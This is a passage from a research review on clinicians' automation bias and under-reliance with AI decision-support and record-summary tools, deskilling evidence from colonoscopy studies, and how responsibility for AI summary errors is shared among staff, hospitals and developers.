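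The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones, which raised the number of correct answers from 521 to 608. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one did worse.

The team then used two measures of how well people rely on advice. Adoption of correct advice is how often physicians switched to CORA's answer when they were wrong at first and CORA was right. Resistance to incorrect advice is how often physicians did not switch to CORA's answer when they were right at first and CORA was wrong. An ideal user would score 100% on both, while someone who accepted everything would score 100% on adoption and zero on resistance.

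| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted correct advice | Resisted incorrect advice |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |
| All decisions | 110 of 171 (64.3%) | 31 of 48 (64.6%) |

Overall, the physicians were selective. But when a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, resistance fell from 92% to 34.8%. Physicians gave up a correct answer to wrong advice 17 times, and in 15 of those cases they thought a citation supported the advice. (In the other six of the 23 spoiled answers, CORA had been right, and the physician switched to something else.)

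It was reasonable for the physicians to trust answers that seemed well supported. On questions rated by three physicians, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of the three found a supporting citation and 65.8% of the time when they did not. The passages that misled them were about the right disease or drug but did not settle the question. Duke's dosing error could mislead in the same way, because someone glancing at the cited note would find the right drug and a recent change of dose.

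The drop in resistance is based on only 48 decisions, 23 of them with a citation that looked supportive. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% figure is 17.2% to 52.6%. Chanda and colleagues also did not assign supportive citations at random. A physician who already half-believed CORA's answer may have been more likely to see support for it, in which case the citation did not cause the change of mind. No group reconsidered its answers without CORA, so part of the overall gain could come from taking a second look. The physicians also answered exam-style questions using medical literature, with no patient and no patient record to search.

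### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The CORA study relied on mistakes the software happened to make, but other researchers have inserted mistakes deliberately. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

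Physicians who received error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those whose recommendations included errors. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Both groups received good advice on three of the cases, so the loss on the cases with flawed advice was probably about 28 points.

Still, this trial compared good AI advice with bad AI advice and had no group working without AI. Some of the 14-point difference could come from the second group missing out on good advice rather than being harmed by wrong advice. The trial does show that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to wrong advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and a newer version of ChatGPT, also planted errors in three of six cases and found that accuracy warnings raised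 scores by 7.6 points.

In other settings, wrong advice does much less damage. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a crossover trial in which pathologists read lung samples with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and its wrong advice did harm in 12 of those 120, about a tenth. Because these errors arose naturally, some may have fallen on samples that the pathologists would have misread without AI, where the advice could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one.

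The harm from commission errors depends on how often the output is wrong and how often users accept wrong output. In the lung trial, the output was wrong about 2.3% of the time and users accepted about 10% of the wrong output, which gives a harmful change in about 0.2% of readings. In the mammogram experiment, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, far too many for a real product.

Wu and colleagues warn that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept the errors that remain. Total harm could still fall. If a system's error rate drops from 10% to 2% while users go from accepting 30% of its errors to accepting 60%, the share of outputs that are both wrong and accepted falls from 3% to 1.2%. Patients would be safer overall, but when the system did make an error, the clinician would be twice as likely to accept it.

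### Harmful advice in Kenyan clinics

Evidence from ordinary practice comes from Penda Health's clinics, where patients mostly see clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. In 2024, before the traffic-light version, officers could click a button in the record to send the visit's notes to GPT-4o for advice. For *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had physicians review 1,469 such encounters at 16 clinics from July to September 2024.

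The reviewers found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 encounters (7.8%), and rated 37 as major concerns and 78 as minor. Officers fully adopted the harmful advice in 25 of these encounters and partly adopted it in 42, so it ended up in the final documentation of 67 encounters. In 118 encounters, the tool removed a risk present in the officer's first notes, fully in 67 and partly in 51. Follow-up reviews found no patients injured by the harmful advice.

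By these figures, officers acted on 58% of the harmful recommendations but only 22% of the beneficial ones. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that officers were much more likely to act on harmful guidance, but inertia could account for much of the gap, since officers changed nothing in response to the model in 62% of encounters. When the team audited the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong test or treatment already in the officer's notes. An officer who ignored the model in such a case would keep the mistake and appear to have adopted harmful advice, whereas ignoring a correction would count as rejecting good advice.

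These cases are still a worry because an officer who asks for a second opinion and hears no objection may feel surer of a wrong plan, which would be an omission error. We cannot tell from the records whether this happened. The evaluation also had no comparison group. Many of the major concerns were judgement calls, and a single reviewer contributed ten of the 37.

### Ignoring correct advice

In 362 of the Kenyan encounters, the officer went ahead with a risky plan despite helpful guidance from the model. Under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice, was therefore more than five times as common in these records as adopting harmful advice.

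Making the advice harder to overlook did not solve this. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report a 2025 trial in the same network. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without a version of the tool that ran automatically. Officers who had the tool wrote better notes and more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of their patients and 2.0% of the other officers' patients, and the adjusted difference was not statistically significant.

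An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and judged the advice safe and appropriate in about 92% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 716 cases. The officers had met the patients and may have had reasons the reviewers could not see, but that seems unlikely to explain most of those cases.

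American physicians also leave good advice unused. Wu and colleagues randomly varied whether 101 generalist physicians could use AI as they wrote management plans for six cases each. Plans were better with AI, but many physicians with access made little use of it, and those who used it averaged only 1.8 exchanges per case. They often left out its good recommendations and scored below the best models working alone. If they had added every recommendation GPT-5.4 gave them, the resulting plans would have scored higher than both the plans they wrote and the model's. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a similar result from a 2024 trial, in which physicians scored 76% with a language model and 74% without one, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group.

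Under-reliance also reduced accuracy more than over-reliance did in the CORA study. The physicians rejected correct advice in 61 of the 171 cases where it would have helped. If they had accepted it in all 171 and never changed a right answer to a wrong one, they would have scored 94% instead of 82.6%. Copying every answer from CORA would have raised their score to 87.5%, but they would also have accepted all 92 of its wrong answers.

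Clinicians do not always use AI text unchanged. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in hospitals that tried AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, few clinicians used the drafts, and those who did nearly always edited them. In a trial reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, specialists saw some patients with a chatbot's help and others without it. The researchers could not tell the two sets of notes apart, which suggests that the specialists were not copying the chatbot's assessments.

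The same clinician can accept a wrong answer because a citation looks right and ignore a correct warning because the waiting room is full. In both cases, she has not looked closely enough to tell good advice from bad, so it is too simple to say that clinicians trust AI too much.

### What carries over to patient summaries

All the trials with planted errors described here tested diagnoses or image ratings. None gave clinicians a patient record summary that contained a false statement or left out an important fact. Applying their results to ChatEHR or Scout therefore requires some inference.

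Radiologists, pathologists and generalist physicians all followed some wrong outputs, whether numbers, categories or text, so clinicians would probably follow some wrong record summaries too. The size of the effect is much less certain.

Errors in a summary could be easier to catch than those in the trials. A coordinator who doubts the date of a heart scan can check it in the report, whereas deciding if a textbook passage justifies a diagnosis takes judgement. But summary errors could also be harder to catch, because users often have no answer of their own to compare with the summary. CORA's physicians and the pathologists had already committed to an answer, but a doctor who asks ChatEHR what happened at another hospital usually does not know.

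The same difference limits what we can learn from studies of AI-drafted notes. *For the record* cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A clinician checking a note of her own consultation knows what was said, so she will probably catch more mistakes than someone reading a summary of ten years of another clinic's records.

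The trials did not measure how often people miss an omission compared with a false statement, so they offer almost no guidance on facts missing from a summary.

The evidence is also weakest for the people with the least authority to question what they see. Nearly all the participants in these studies were physicians or others who diagnose and prescribe. TDAI's *Setting New Standards for Human–AI Teaming in Safety-Critical Settings* (2025) describes one of the largest experiments with nursing staff, which had more than 450 nursing students but only 12 licensed nurses. Experience reduced reliance on AI among radiologists and pathologists, and it may do the same for coordinators in work they know well. An experienced coordinator might notice at once that a transplant file has no transfusion history, but have no way of telling that the summary describes severe valve disease as moderate.

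## What happens to clinical skill

A coordinator who notices at once that a transplant file has no transfusion history has probably put together hundreds of these files by hand. If Scout puts them together for her, she gets less practice. A coordinator who starts next year may get almost none, but will still have to check Scout's work.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling

In *Preserving clinical skills in the age of AI assistance*, Berzin and Topol (Lancet, 2025) distinguish three kinds of harm. Deskilling is losing a skill through lack of use. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because the system did the task throughout one's training. Mis-skilling is learning the system's errors or biases as if they were good practice.

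In one group of accounts that Germenis (2026) reviews in *Ontological deskilling*, clinicians lose skill because they do a task less often and are corrected less often. A doctor who builds a timeline by hand and misdates a scan will often find out when the next document shows a different date. Doctors who check finished summaries get fewer such corrections, because a daily user may go weeks without encountering an error that matters.

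Never-skilling mainly threatens trainees. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) gives the example of trainees who don't practise making a differential diagnosis, the list of conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms, because AI always writes the first one. Liu and colleagues, as reported by Cottingham (2026), propose that trainees may also fail to learn when to trust an output and when to verify it, and may stop noticing when they are unsure. Experienced staff can be affected too because, as *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* points out, expertise is uneven. For example, a nurse with twenty years on a surgical ward is a beginner when she joins the transplant team.

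Mis-skilling could happen if a summary tool regularly left out old transfusions. A new coordinator who read hundreds of its summaries might conclude that transfusions hardly matter and leave them off her own lists. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* argues that mis-skilling can happen at any stage of a career, and cites clinicians who dropped a correct judgement after wrong advice from AI. But that only shows over-reliance in a single case. To show mis-skilling, researchers would have to find people repeating the error later, when they worked without the AI.

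### The skills these systems take over

Most discussion of deskilling is about diagnosis and contact with patients. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine*, a 2025 review by Natali and colleagues, used the competencies that the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians test and identified physical examination, differential diagnosis, clinical judgement and communication with patients as vulnerable. Systems that assemble the patient record also take over skills that get less attention, starting with searching for information.

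Searching a record well means knowing where a fact is likely to be and what indirect evidence of it looks like. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026) describes clinicians working with software that extracts data from charts. One explained that when nobody has written down a patient's performance status, a measure of how well someone manages daily life, you can look in the latest notes for mentions of a walking aid or a nursing home. The clinicians also knew which patients would make a good test for the software, such as those whose cancer had changed stage. Most had reviewed charts by hand before, which is probably how they knew.

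Someone who reads the whole record also has to judge which facts matter and which document to believe when two conflict. The clinicians in that study noted that colleagues and projects might settle such conflicts differently. If a summary gives one version without mentioning the conflict, the user doesn't know there was a choice to make.

Building a patient's timeline is partly clerical, but it can change a diagnosis. A doctor who puts the events in order may see that a rash began two days before the patient started the drug blamed for it. Noticing what is missing from a file depends on knowing what a complete one contains, which people learn largely by completing files.

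Software that only reads records could still weaken doctors' skill at taking a history, because a doctor who arrives with a finished summary may ask the patient to confirm it instead of asking what happened. The man with kidney disease, who stopped one of his drugs a month ago, might say yes to a list read out quickly and mention the change only if someone asked how he takes his tablets.

Ambient scribes listen to a consultation and draft the note. *The Promise of Ambient AI Technology in Medical Education* argues that writing notes helps clinicians organise their thoughts and find gaps in their knowledge, and that these skills may weaken when a scribe does the writing. The Association of American Medical Colleges lists note-writing among 13 core activities that new graduates should be able to perform, according to *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe*.

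Handing over a patient takes similar thought, because the outgoing doctor has to work out what is unresolved and what the next team must do about it. A doctor who approves an AI draft can skip this step. In Groningen, GPT-4o's weakest discharge summaries left out the management plan, among other things.

Coordinators have skills of their own, such as spotting an unsafe discharge. Suppose a doctor has cleared an 80-year-old woman to go home. A physiotherapist has noted that she uses a walking frame, her address is a third-floor flat, and a nurse has recorded a call saying that the daughter who cares for her is ill. Nobody has written that the discharge is unsafe, but a good coordinator will put these facts together and stop it. The coordinator may also know things that are in no record, such as which nursing homes accept patients on intravenous antibiotics.

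### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A standard measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the percentage of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

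In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI in November and December 2021 to mark possible growths on the screen during examinations. The centres then used it on some days and switched it off on others. The researchers compared examinations without AI from roughly the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the change, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

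The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had practised for an average of 27.6 years. In examinations without AI, their adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the 648 later patients. After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower than before.

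The deskilling result comes from an observational before-and-after study, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed to the fall. Some accounts call the study a randomised trial, probably because the centres were taking part in one, ACCEPT, which decided at random whether AI was on or off on a given day.

The caseload grew after Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, because the centres used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. Examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the study had no data on how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

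Patients in the second period were also slightly younger, which would lower detection, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The analysis adjusted for age and sex, but it could not fully account for differences in why patients came, because the reason was unknown for more than a third of them.

Some of the fall may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The two highest starting rates, 29.4% and 39.7%, fell the most, by 8.4 and 12.1 points. If they were unusually high by chance that autumn, they would have dropped without AI. Only a longer record from before the change could settle this.

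Even with AI switched on, the centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had AI, though this difference could be due to chance. Detection could have fallen both with and without AI because of a heavier caseload, different patients, or doctors becoming less careful in general.

The speed of the fall is also puzzling. Budzyń and colleagues argue that ordinary drift cannot explain it, because the skill of such experienced doctors was unlikely to change much over a few months. But for the same reason, AI is unlikely to have destroyed an ability built over decades. If AI did cause the fall, the doctors probably still knew how to find adenomas but searched less attentively. The researchers suggest that the doctors became less motivated and focused without AI, and they cite an earlier eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when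 AI was on. A lapse of attention would still harm patients, but it might be much easier to reverse than a loss of ability.

The clinical importance of the missed adenomas is uncertain too. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was almost the same in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). The doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

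Several groups of doctors wrote to the journal about the study. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied in December 2025, calling the work hypothesis-generating and asking for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Japan and Norway found no decline

Two later publications cover a longer period. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) reports on a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms from 2021 to 2023. The study matched patients examined with AI to patients examined without it, which left 4,712 colonoscopies by 53 endoscopists, according to an *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). Adenoma detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Endoscopists who were good at finding adenomas before AI was introduced maintained a higher detection rate, and the others' rate did not change significantly.

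As in Poland, the Japanese doctors worked both with and without AI in the same period, so this is the closer comparison. But the matching was imperfect, and invasive cancers were more common in patients examined without AI (1.8% compared with 0.7%). In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), the Japanese team attribute this to chance or to unmeasured differences between the patients. They report no sign of deskilling, but conclude that studies differ too much to settle the question.

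The Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), measured performance after AI was taken away. Thirteen endoscopists performed a total of 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The team counted how often the doctors found a polyp (any growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm.

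| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Among the experienced doctors, three did worse than before and three did better. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while the AI was on, but most of this advantage disappeared once the team adjusted for differences between patients and looked at the final phase.

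Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. Endoscopists in Poland were still using AI on other days, but those in Norway had stopped, so any lapse in their attention could have worn off. This explanation fits both results, but the Japanese doctors were also still using AI and their performance did not decline.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out deskilling. The less experienced doctors gained roughly a year and a half of practice between the first and last phases, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The measure also excluded polyps under 5 mm, which are easy to miss. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio comparing the last phase with the first was 0.93, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. The Polish estimate of 0.69 is outside that range, but its interval of 0.53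 to 0.89 overlaps with it, so the two studies may disagree less than their main results suggest.

Given the three studies, a large and lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists seems unlikely over a few years, but a smaller or temporary decline is quite possible.

### Almost no evidence about reading records

Finding a growth on a video is very different from reconstructing ten years of illness from notes, and searches of the medical literature since June 2025 found no study that measured how well clinicians review or summarise a record unaided after they have used a summary tool. Studies of these tools generally measure other outcomes. For example, *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries* examined time spent in the chart and users' opinions after NYU Langone Health in New York gave Epic's summaries to 22 volunteer clinicians in November 2024.

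Direct evidence, meaning studies of clinicians' unassisted skill after exposure to AI, is scarce across medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* drew on a search of four databases in July and August 2026 and found only the Polish study. One person selected the paper's sources without aiming to be exhaustive, and the paper missed the Japanese and Norwegian studies. Even with those two added, almost all the direct evidence about experienced doctors comes from colonoscopy. None of the three studies included nurses or coordinators.

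Reviews can make the evidence for deskilling look stronger by counting errors that clinicians make while using AI. According to a published summary, Heudel and colleagues' scoping review *Artificial intelligence in medicine* cites a 12% rise in false-positive recalls when radiologists received wrong prompts as evidence of deskilling. It also cites pathologists who reversed more than 30% of their diagnoses under time pressure. Such errors are signs of automation bias and don't show how the same doctors would later perform without AI.

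Surveys and interviews show that people worry about deskilling. In *Perceptions, Attitudes, and Use of AI by Medical Students*, medical students in France mentioned fear of losing skills. In *Stakeholder Perspectives of Implementation Barriers of Artificial Intelligence in Eye Care*, every interviewee in the group responsible for delivering the innovation raised over-reliance and deskilling as a risk. These people may be right, but their answers don't measure anyone's skill.

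Research on programmers provides some indirect evidence. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in January 2026, 52 mostly junior programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz soon afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. Participants who asked the AI for explanations tended to do better than those who let it write the code. This result supports the idea of never-skilling, but the trial was a single short session and did not involve clinicians.

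Evidence is lacking partly because Stanford and Duke began offering ChatEHR and Scout to larger groups only in September 2025, so any slow loss of skill would be hard to see yet. It would probably appear first among the heaviest users. Duke could look for it with fairly little extra work, because its randomised trial already has grades and times for 20 people who filled in forms without Scout. If the same people filled in forms for new charts of similar difficulty without Scout a year later, the hospital would have a first measurement, although it would also need a comparison group that had rarely used the tool.

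### Which skills can safely lapse

Some clinicians think losing certain skills would be acceptable. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less when a tool does it reliably, and give more attention to the rest. For example, an endoscopist who spends less effort scanning each frame can take more care to expose the whole bowel lining. They compare this to what happened with calculators and autopilot.

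Surgery has precedents for the loss of a skill. Surgeons once operated routinely on stomach ulcers, but drugs now cure most of them, and few patients are worse off because younger surgeons have rarely done the operation. Keyhole surgery has also largely replaced the open operation to remove a gallbladder, but a surgeon may still have to switch to open surgery when a keyhole operation runs into trouble. The patients who need the open operation are often the most difficult cases, and their surgeon may have had little practice at it.

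AI may also help clinicians build skill. *From de-skilling to up-skilling* argues that AI now mostly augments physicians, though it accepts that over-reliance could be especially harmful early in a career. The most encouraging data come from *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (2025), which compared endoscopists trained with AI to those trained without it. In later independent work, the AI-trained doctors had an adenoma detection rate 5.3 percentage points higher and spent 0.8 minutes longer inspecting the bowel. The study covered 6,000 patients but only six endoscopists, so the AI-trained doctors may simply have been more careful to begin with. In Norway, less experienced doctors kept no clear benefit after the AI was removed.

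The opposing argument is that someone still has to detect the system's errors and keep working when it fails. El Tarhouny and Farghaly (2026), in *Deskilling dilemma*, are most concerned about early-career clinicians. According to BMJ, junior doctors may lack the experience to notice a flawed assumption or missing context, so their oversight of AI is fragile.

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when automation is "absent, degraded, or misleading". The two sides still disagree about how many abilities those are, and whether people can keep them without doing the task regularly.

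Clinicians' ability to catch an AI tool's errors could matter more than their ability to work without it, even though outages get much of the attention. As an invented example, suppose clinicians and a tool each get 90% of cases right when working alone. Clinicians who catch half of the tool's errors will reach 95% with its help. Now suppose that after some years they catch only a tenth of its errors and get only 80% right alone. If the tool is down 1% of the time, their worse unaided work lowers average accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. Their worse checking lowers it by about 4 points, because accuracy with the tool falls from 95% to 91% the rest of the time. A real outage could be more dangerous than its average effect suggests, because it affects a whole hospital at once.

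A skill can lapse with little loss if the tool is accurate enough. If the tool were right 99.9% of the time, the loss from worse checking would shrink to about 0.04 points. Hospitals would need to measure that accuracy on the particular task, counting omissions as errors, and nobody has done this well for patient summaries.

A hospital deciding whether to let a skill go could therefore ask whether staff need it to notice the tool's errors or to work during an outage, whether trainees need it to learn something else, and how quickly someone could relearn it. The skills needed during an outage depend on what fails. If only the AI tool fails, staff can still search the EHR by hand, but if the EHR itself fails, they must rely on asking the patient and handing over clearly.

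The table applies these tests to the skills described above. The answers are judgements based on how the systems fail, since no study has tested them.

| Skill | Main reason to keep it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking through tabs and copying out dates | Work continues if the AI tool fails | Enough staff on each shift |
| Searching for indirect or scattered evidence | The tool may miss it | Every user, for the facts their own decisions depend on |
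| Judging which facts matter | A summary may leave out an important fact | Every user |
| Building a timeline | Old findings can look new | Clinicians who diagnose, and coordinators for time-limited tests |
| Noticing what is missing | Citations don't reveal omissions | Every user |
| Taking a history | Some facts are in no record, and the EHR may be down | Everyone who assesses patients |
| Handing over a patient | The next team needs the plan, even in an outage | Everyone who transfers care |
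| Spotting an unsafe discharge | The danger may be spread over several notes or recorded nowhere | Coordinators and discharging clinicians |

Only the first skill looks safe for most people to lose, and much of the time these tools save probably comes from replacing it. But many clinicians learned the other skills by clicking through tabs. A coordinator who has spent years reading whole files may be able to stop without much harm. A new coordinator might need to assemble some files by hand first, even though Scout could do it faster, because she will later have to notice when Scout has left something out.

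## Dividing responsibility among clinicians, coordinators, hospitals and developers

Suppose Scout leaves the old transfusion out of a summary, the new coordinator doesn't notice, and the mistake harms the patient. She put the file together, but the physicians at the transplant meeting accepted it, the hospital set the standard search window at two years, and developers decided how the search works. A court might hold one of them liable. Hospitals need to decide separately whether that would be fair, and do so before anything goes wrong, because they have to assign the job of catching such mistakes.

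### Control and knowledge

Since Aristotle, philosophers have usually set two conditions for holding someone responsible. The person must have caused the outcome or had enough control over it, and must have known what they were doing. Coeckelbergh (2019) applies both conditions to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. He assumes that software can't meet either one, because it has no free will or awareness, so the responsible party must be human.

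The political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, accepts ignorance as an excuse only if it was neither deliberate nor negligent. Managers who should have known that a certain kind of mistake was likely cannot use ignorance as an excuse when a subordinate makes one, even if they did not foresee that particular mistake.

By these tests, the physician who makes the decision has the most control at the last moment. Physicians can examine the patient, open the chart or refuse to act. But they don't control what the software retrieved, and they can discover a missing fact only by looking for it or asking the patient.

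The coordinator controls whether the file goes forward and can raise doubts about it. She can't order tests, and her account may not give her access to every page. An experienced coordinator should still question a transplant file with no transfusion history.

The hospital chose the tool and sets the defaults, staffing and training. It can also know things that no single user can, such as the average number of errors per summary, which Stanford's team measured. A doctor who spots a false statement learns about only that one error. A hospital that knows the average can't claim that an unsupported statement was unexpected, even if nobody could have predicted which summary would contain it.

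Developers control the design and can test it before release, but they usually don't see the patient or what staff do with the output. A system may also have more than one developer. At Stanford, the hospital's own staff built ChatEHR and wrote its instructions, but outside companies trained the language models it uses.

### Too many people to blame, or the wrong one

Thompson (1980) described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. In *Patient safety and the problem of many hands*, Dixon-Woods and Pronovost (2016) argue that this problem is one neglected reason patient safety has improved so little.

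In his later work, Thompson argues against blaming only individuals, because this punishes people who could not have prevented the harm, and against blaming only the organisation, because this makes all its members equally guilty or excuses them all. He also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done the same thing, since if it excuses one person it excuses everyone. He proposes naming particular people who must look for faults in how the organisation works and get them fixed, so that everyone knows whom to hold responsible if they fail. These overseers need to be independent and to know the organisation well, but it is difficult to be both because inside knowledge often comes from friendly colleagues.

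A different worry is that nobody is responsible at all. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that this happens with machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer explains in the manual what it will do, so the operator is responsible for using it, and the manufacturer is responsible if it does something else. But if a robot vehicle on Mars learns from its own video which ground is safe and then drives into a hole, neither its operator nor its programmer could have predicted that decision. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible for it.

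The gap is narrower for record summaries because the hospital can measure how often errors occur and what kinds they are. By Thompson's standard, a hospital that could have measured these errors and didn't has no good excuse.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person will be blamed. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology.

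One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no gauge that directly measured the critical water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe that helped start the accident, and had kept the reactor running. Within two weeks, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed the accident mainly to human error.

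Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but they made them by acting on what the control room showed. A coordinator who trusts an incomplete summary is in a similar position, but she can often open the chart and check. The more of the chart she can open and the more time she has to read it, the weaker that excuse is.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, make a similar argument about the law. A clinician may absorb liability for AI recommendations, as a heat sink absorbs heat from a machine, without having any say in how the AI reaches them. In their example, software recommends starting a diabetic patient on insulin, and the doctor can accept this or make her own decision. Deciding before she sees the recommendation helps only if the two match. If they differ, she still has to choose between her own judgement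 and a recommendation she can't fully examine. Lawton and colleagues expect many clinicians to refuse the risk and switch the software off.

They would prefer AI that shows the likely results of each treatment, or highlights the most relevant data, and leaves the decision to the doctor and patient. Scout is closer to this design because Duke built it not to recommend treatment. But a doctor who is free to decide may still have incomplete information.

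### What a shared live view changes

When a test result arrived by letter or phone, often only one person had it. On a shared live view, a ward nurse, a junior doctor, a specialist and a coordinator may all see the same warning within minutes. The shared view gives more people the information they need to prevent harm without giving more people the authority to act on it.

Each party may also assume that someone else will act, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. In *Timely Follow-Up of Abnormal Diagnostic Imaging Test Results in an Outpatient Setting*, Singh, Thomas and colleagues tracked 1,196 alerts about seriously abnormal scans at a Houston veterans' hospital and its clinics in 2007 and 2008. In 92 cases (7.7%), nobody followed up within four weeks. Eleven of those patients were newly diagnosed with cancer. Opening the alert made little difference, as 7.3% of opened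 alerts had no timely follow-up, compared with 9.7% of unopened ones.

In one study, when the software alerted two people instead of one, the odds that nobody followed up in time roughly doubled (odds ratio 1.99, 95% confidence interval 1.06 to 3.48). Seven of the clinicians the researchers phoned volunteered that following up was someone else's job. The second alert went out only when someone other than the patient's regular clinician had ordered the test, so unfamiliarity with the patient could explain part of the increase. The study is also old, and its alerts went to at most two people, whereas ten may see a shared screen.

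Powell, Sittig and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Health Information Technology–Related Outpatient Diagnostic Delays*, found the same confusion among 88 internal investigations across the American veterans' health system. In one, a dermatologist told a patient's regular doctor that the patient should come to the skin clinic, but neither of them placed the order. Eleven investigations involved unclear responsibility for follow-up, and 18 involved poor cover for absent staff. Biopsy results went to a clinician on maternity leave, and scan results to a trainee who had already left. Missing cover for nurses, clerks and coordinators also caused delays. These were all cases that had gone wrong, so the counts don't show how common such failures are.

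A live display of patient data doesn't help if the person responsible for reading it is unavailable. Clinicians surveyed in *The frequency of missed test results and associated treatment delays* rated possible remedies and gave the best score to a standard procedure for results that arrive while the ordering clinician is away.

A coordinator may also see a clinical result that she has no authority to treat. Suppose she is arranging a patient's journey home when a dangerously high potassium result appears. She can't diagnose the cause or change the patient's drugs, but she can hold the ambulance and tell someone who can. Writing a note isn't enough. Powell and colleagues describe a case in which a clinician recorded a critical laboratory result in a note instead of phoning, which delayed the diagnosis of a life-threatening infection.

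The care coordinator needs permission to pause a discharge without first getting a doctor's agreement, because otherwise she has a duty to protect the patient but no means of doing so. Once a doctor has taken over the problem, she isn't responsible for the doctor's medical judgement. If nobody takes it over, she has to keep trying to find someone who will.

The same applies if she asks Scout whether a patient is at low risk after discharge. A clinician has to adopt the answer before anyone acts on it. Nurses at Duke made this kind of request more often than other users did.

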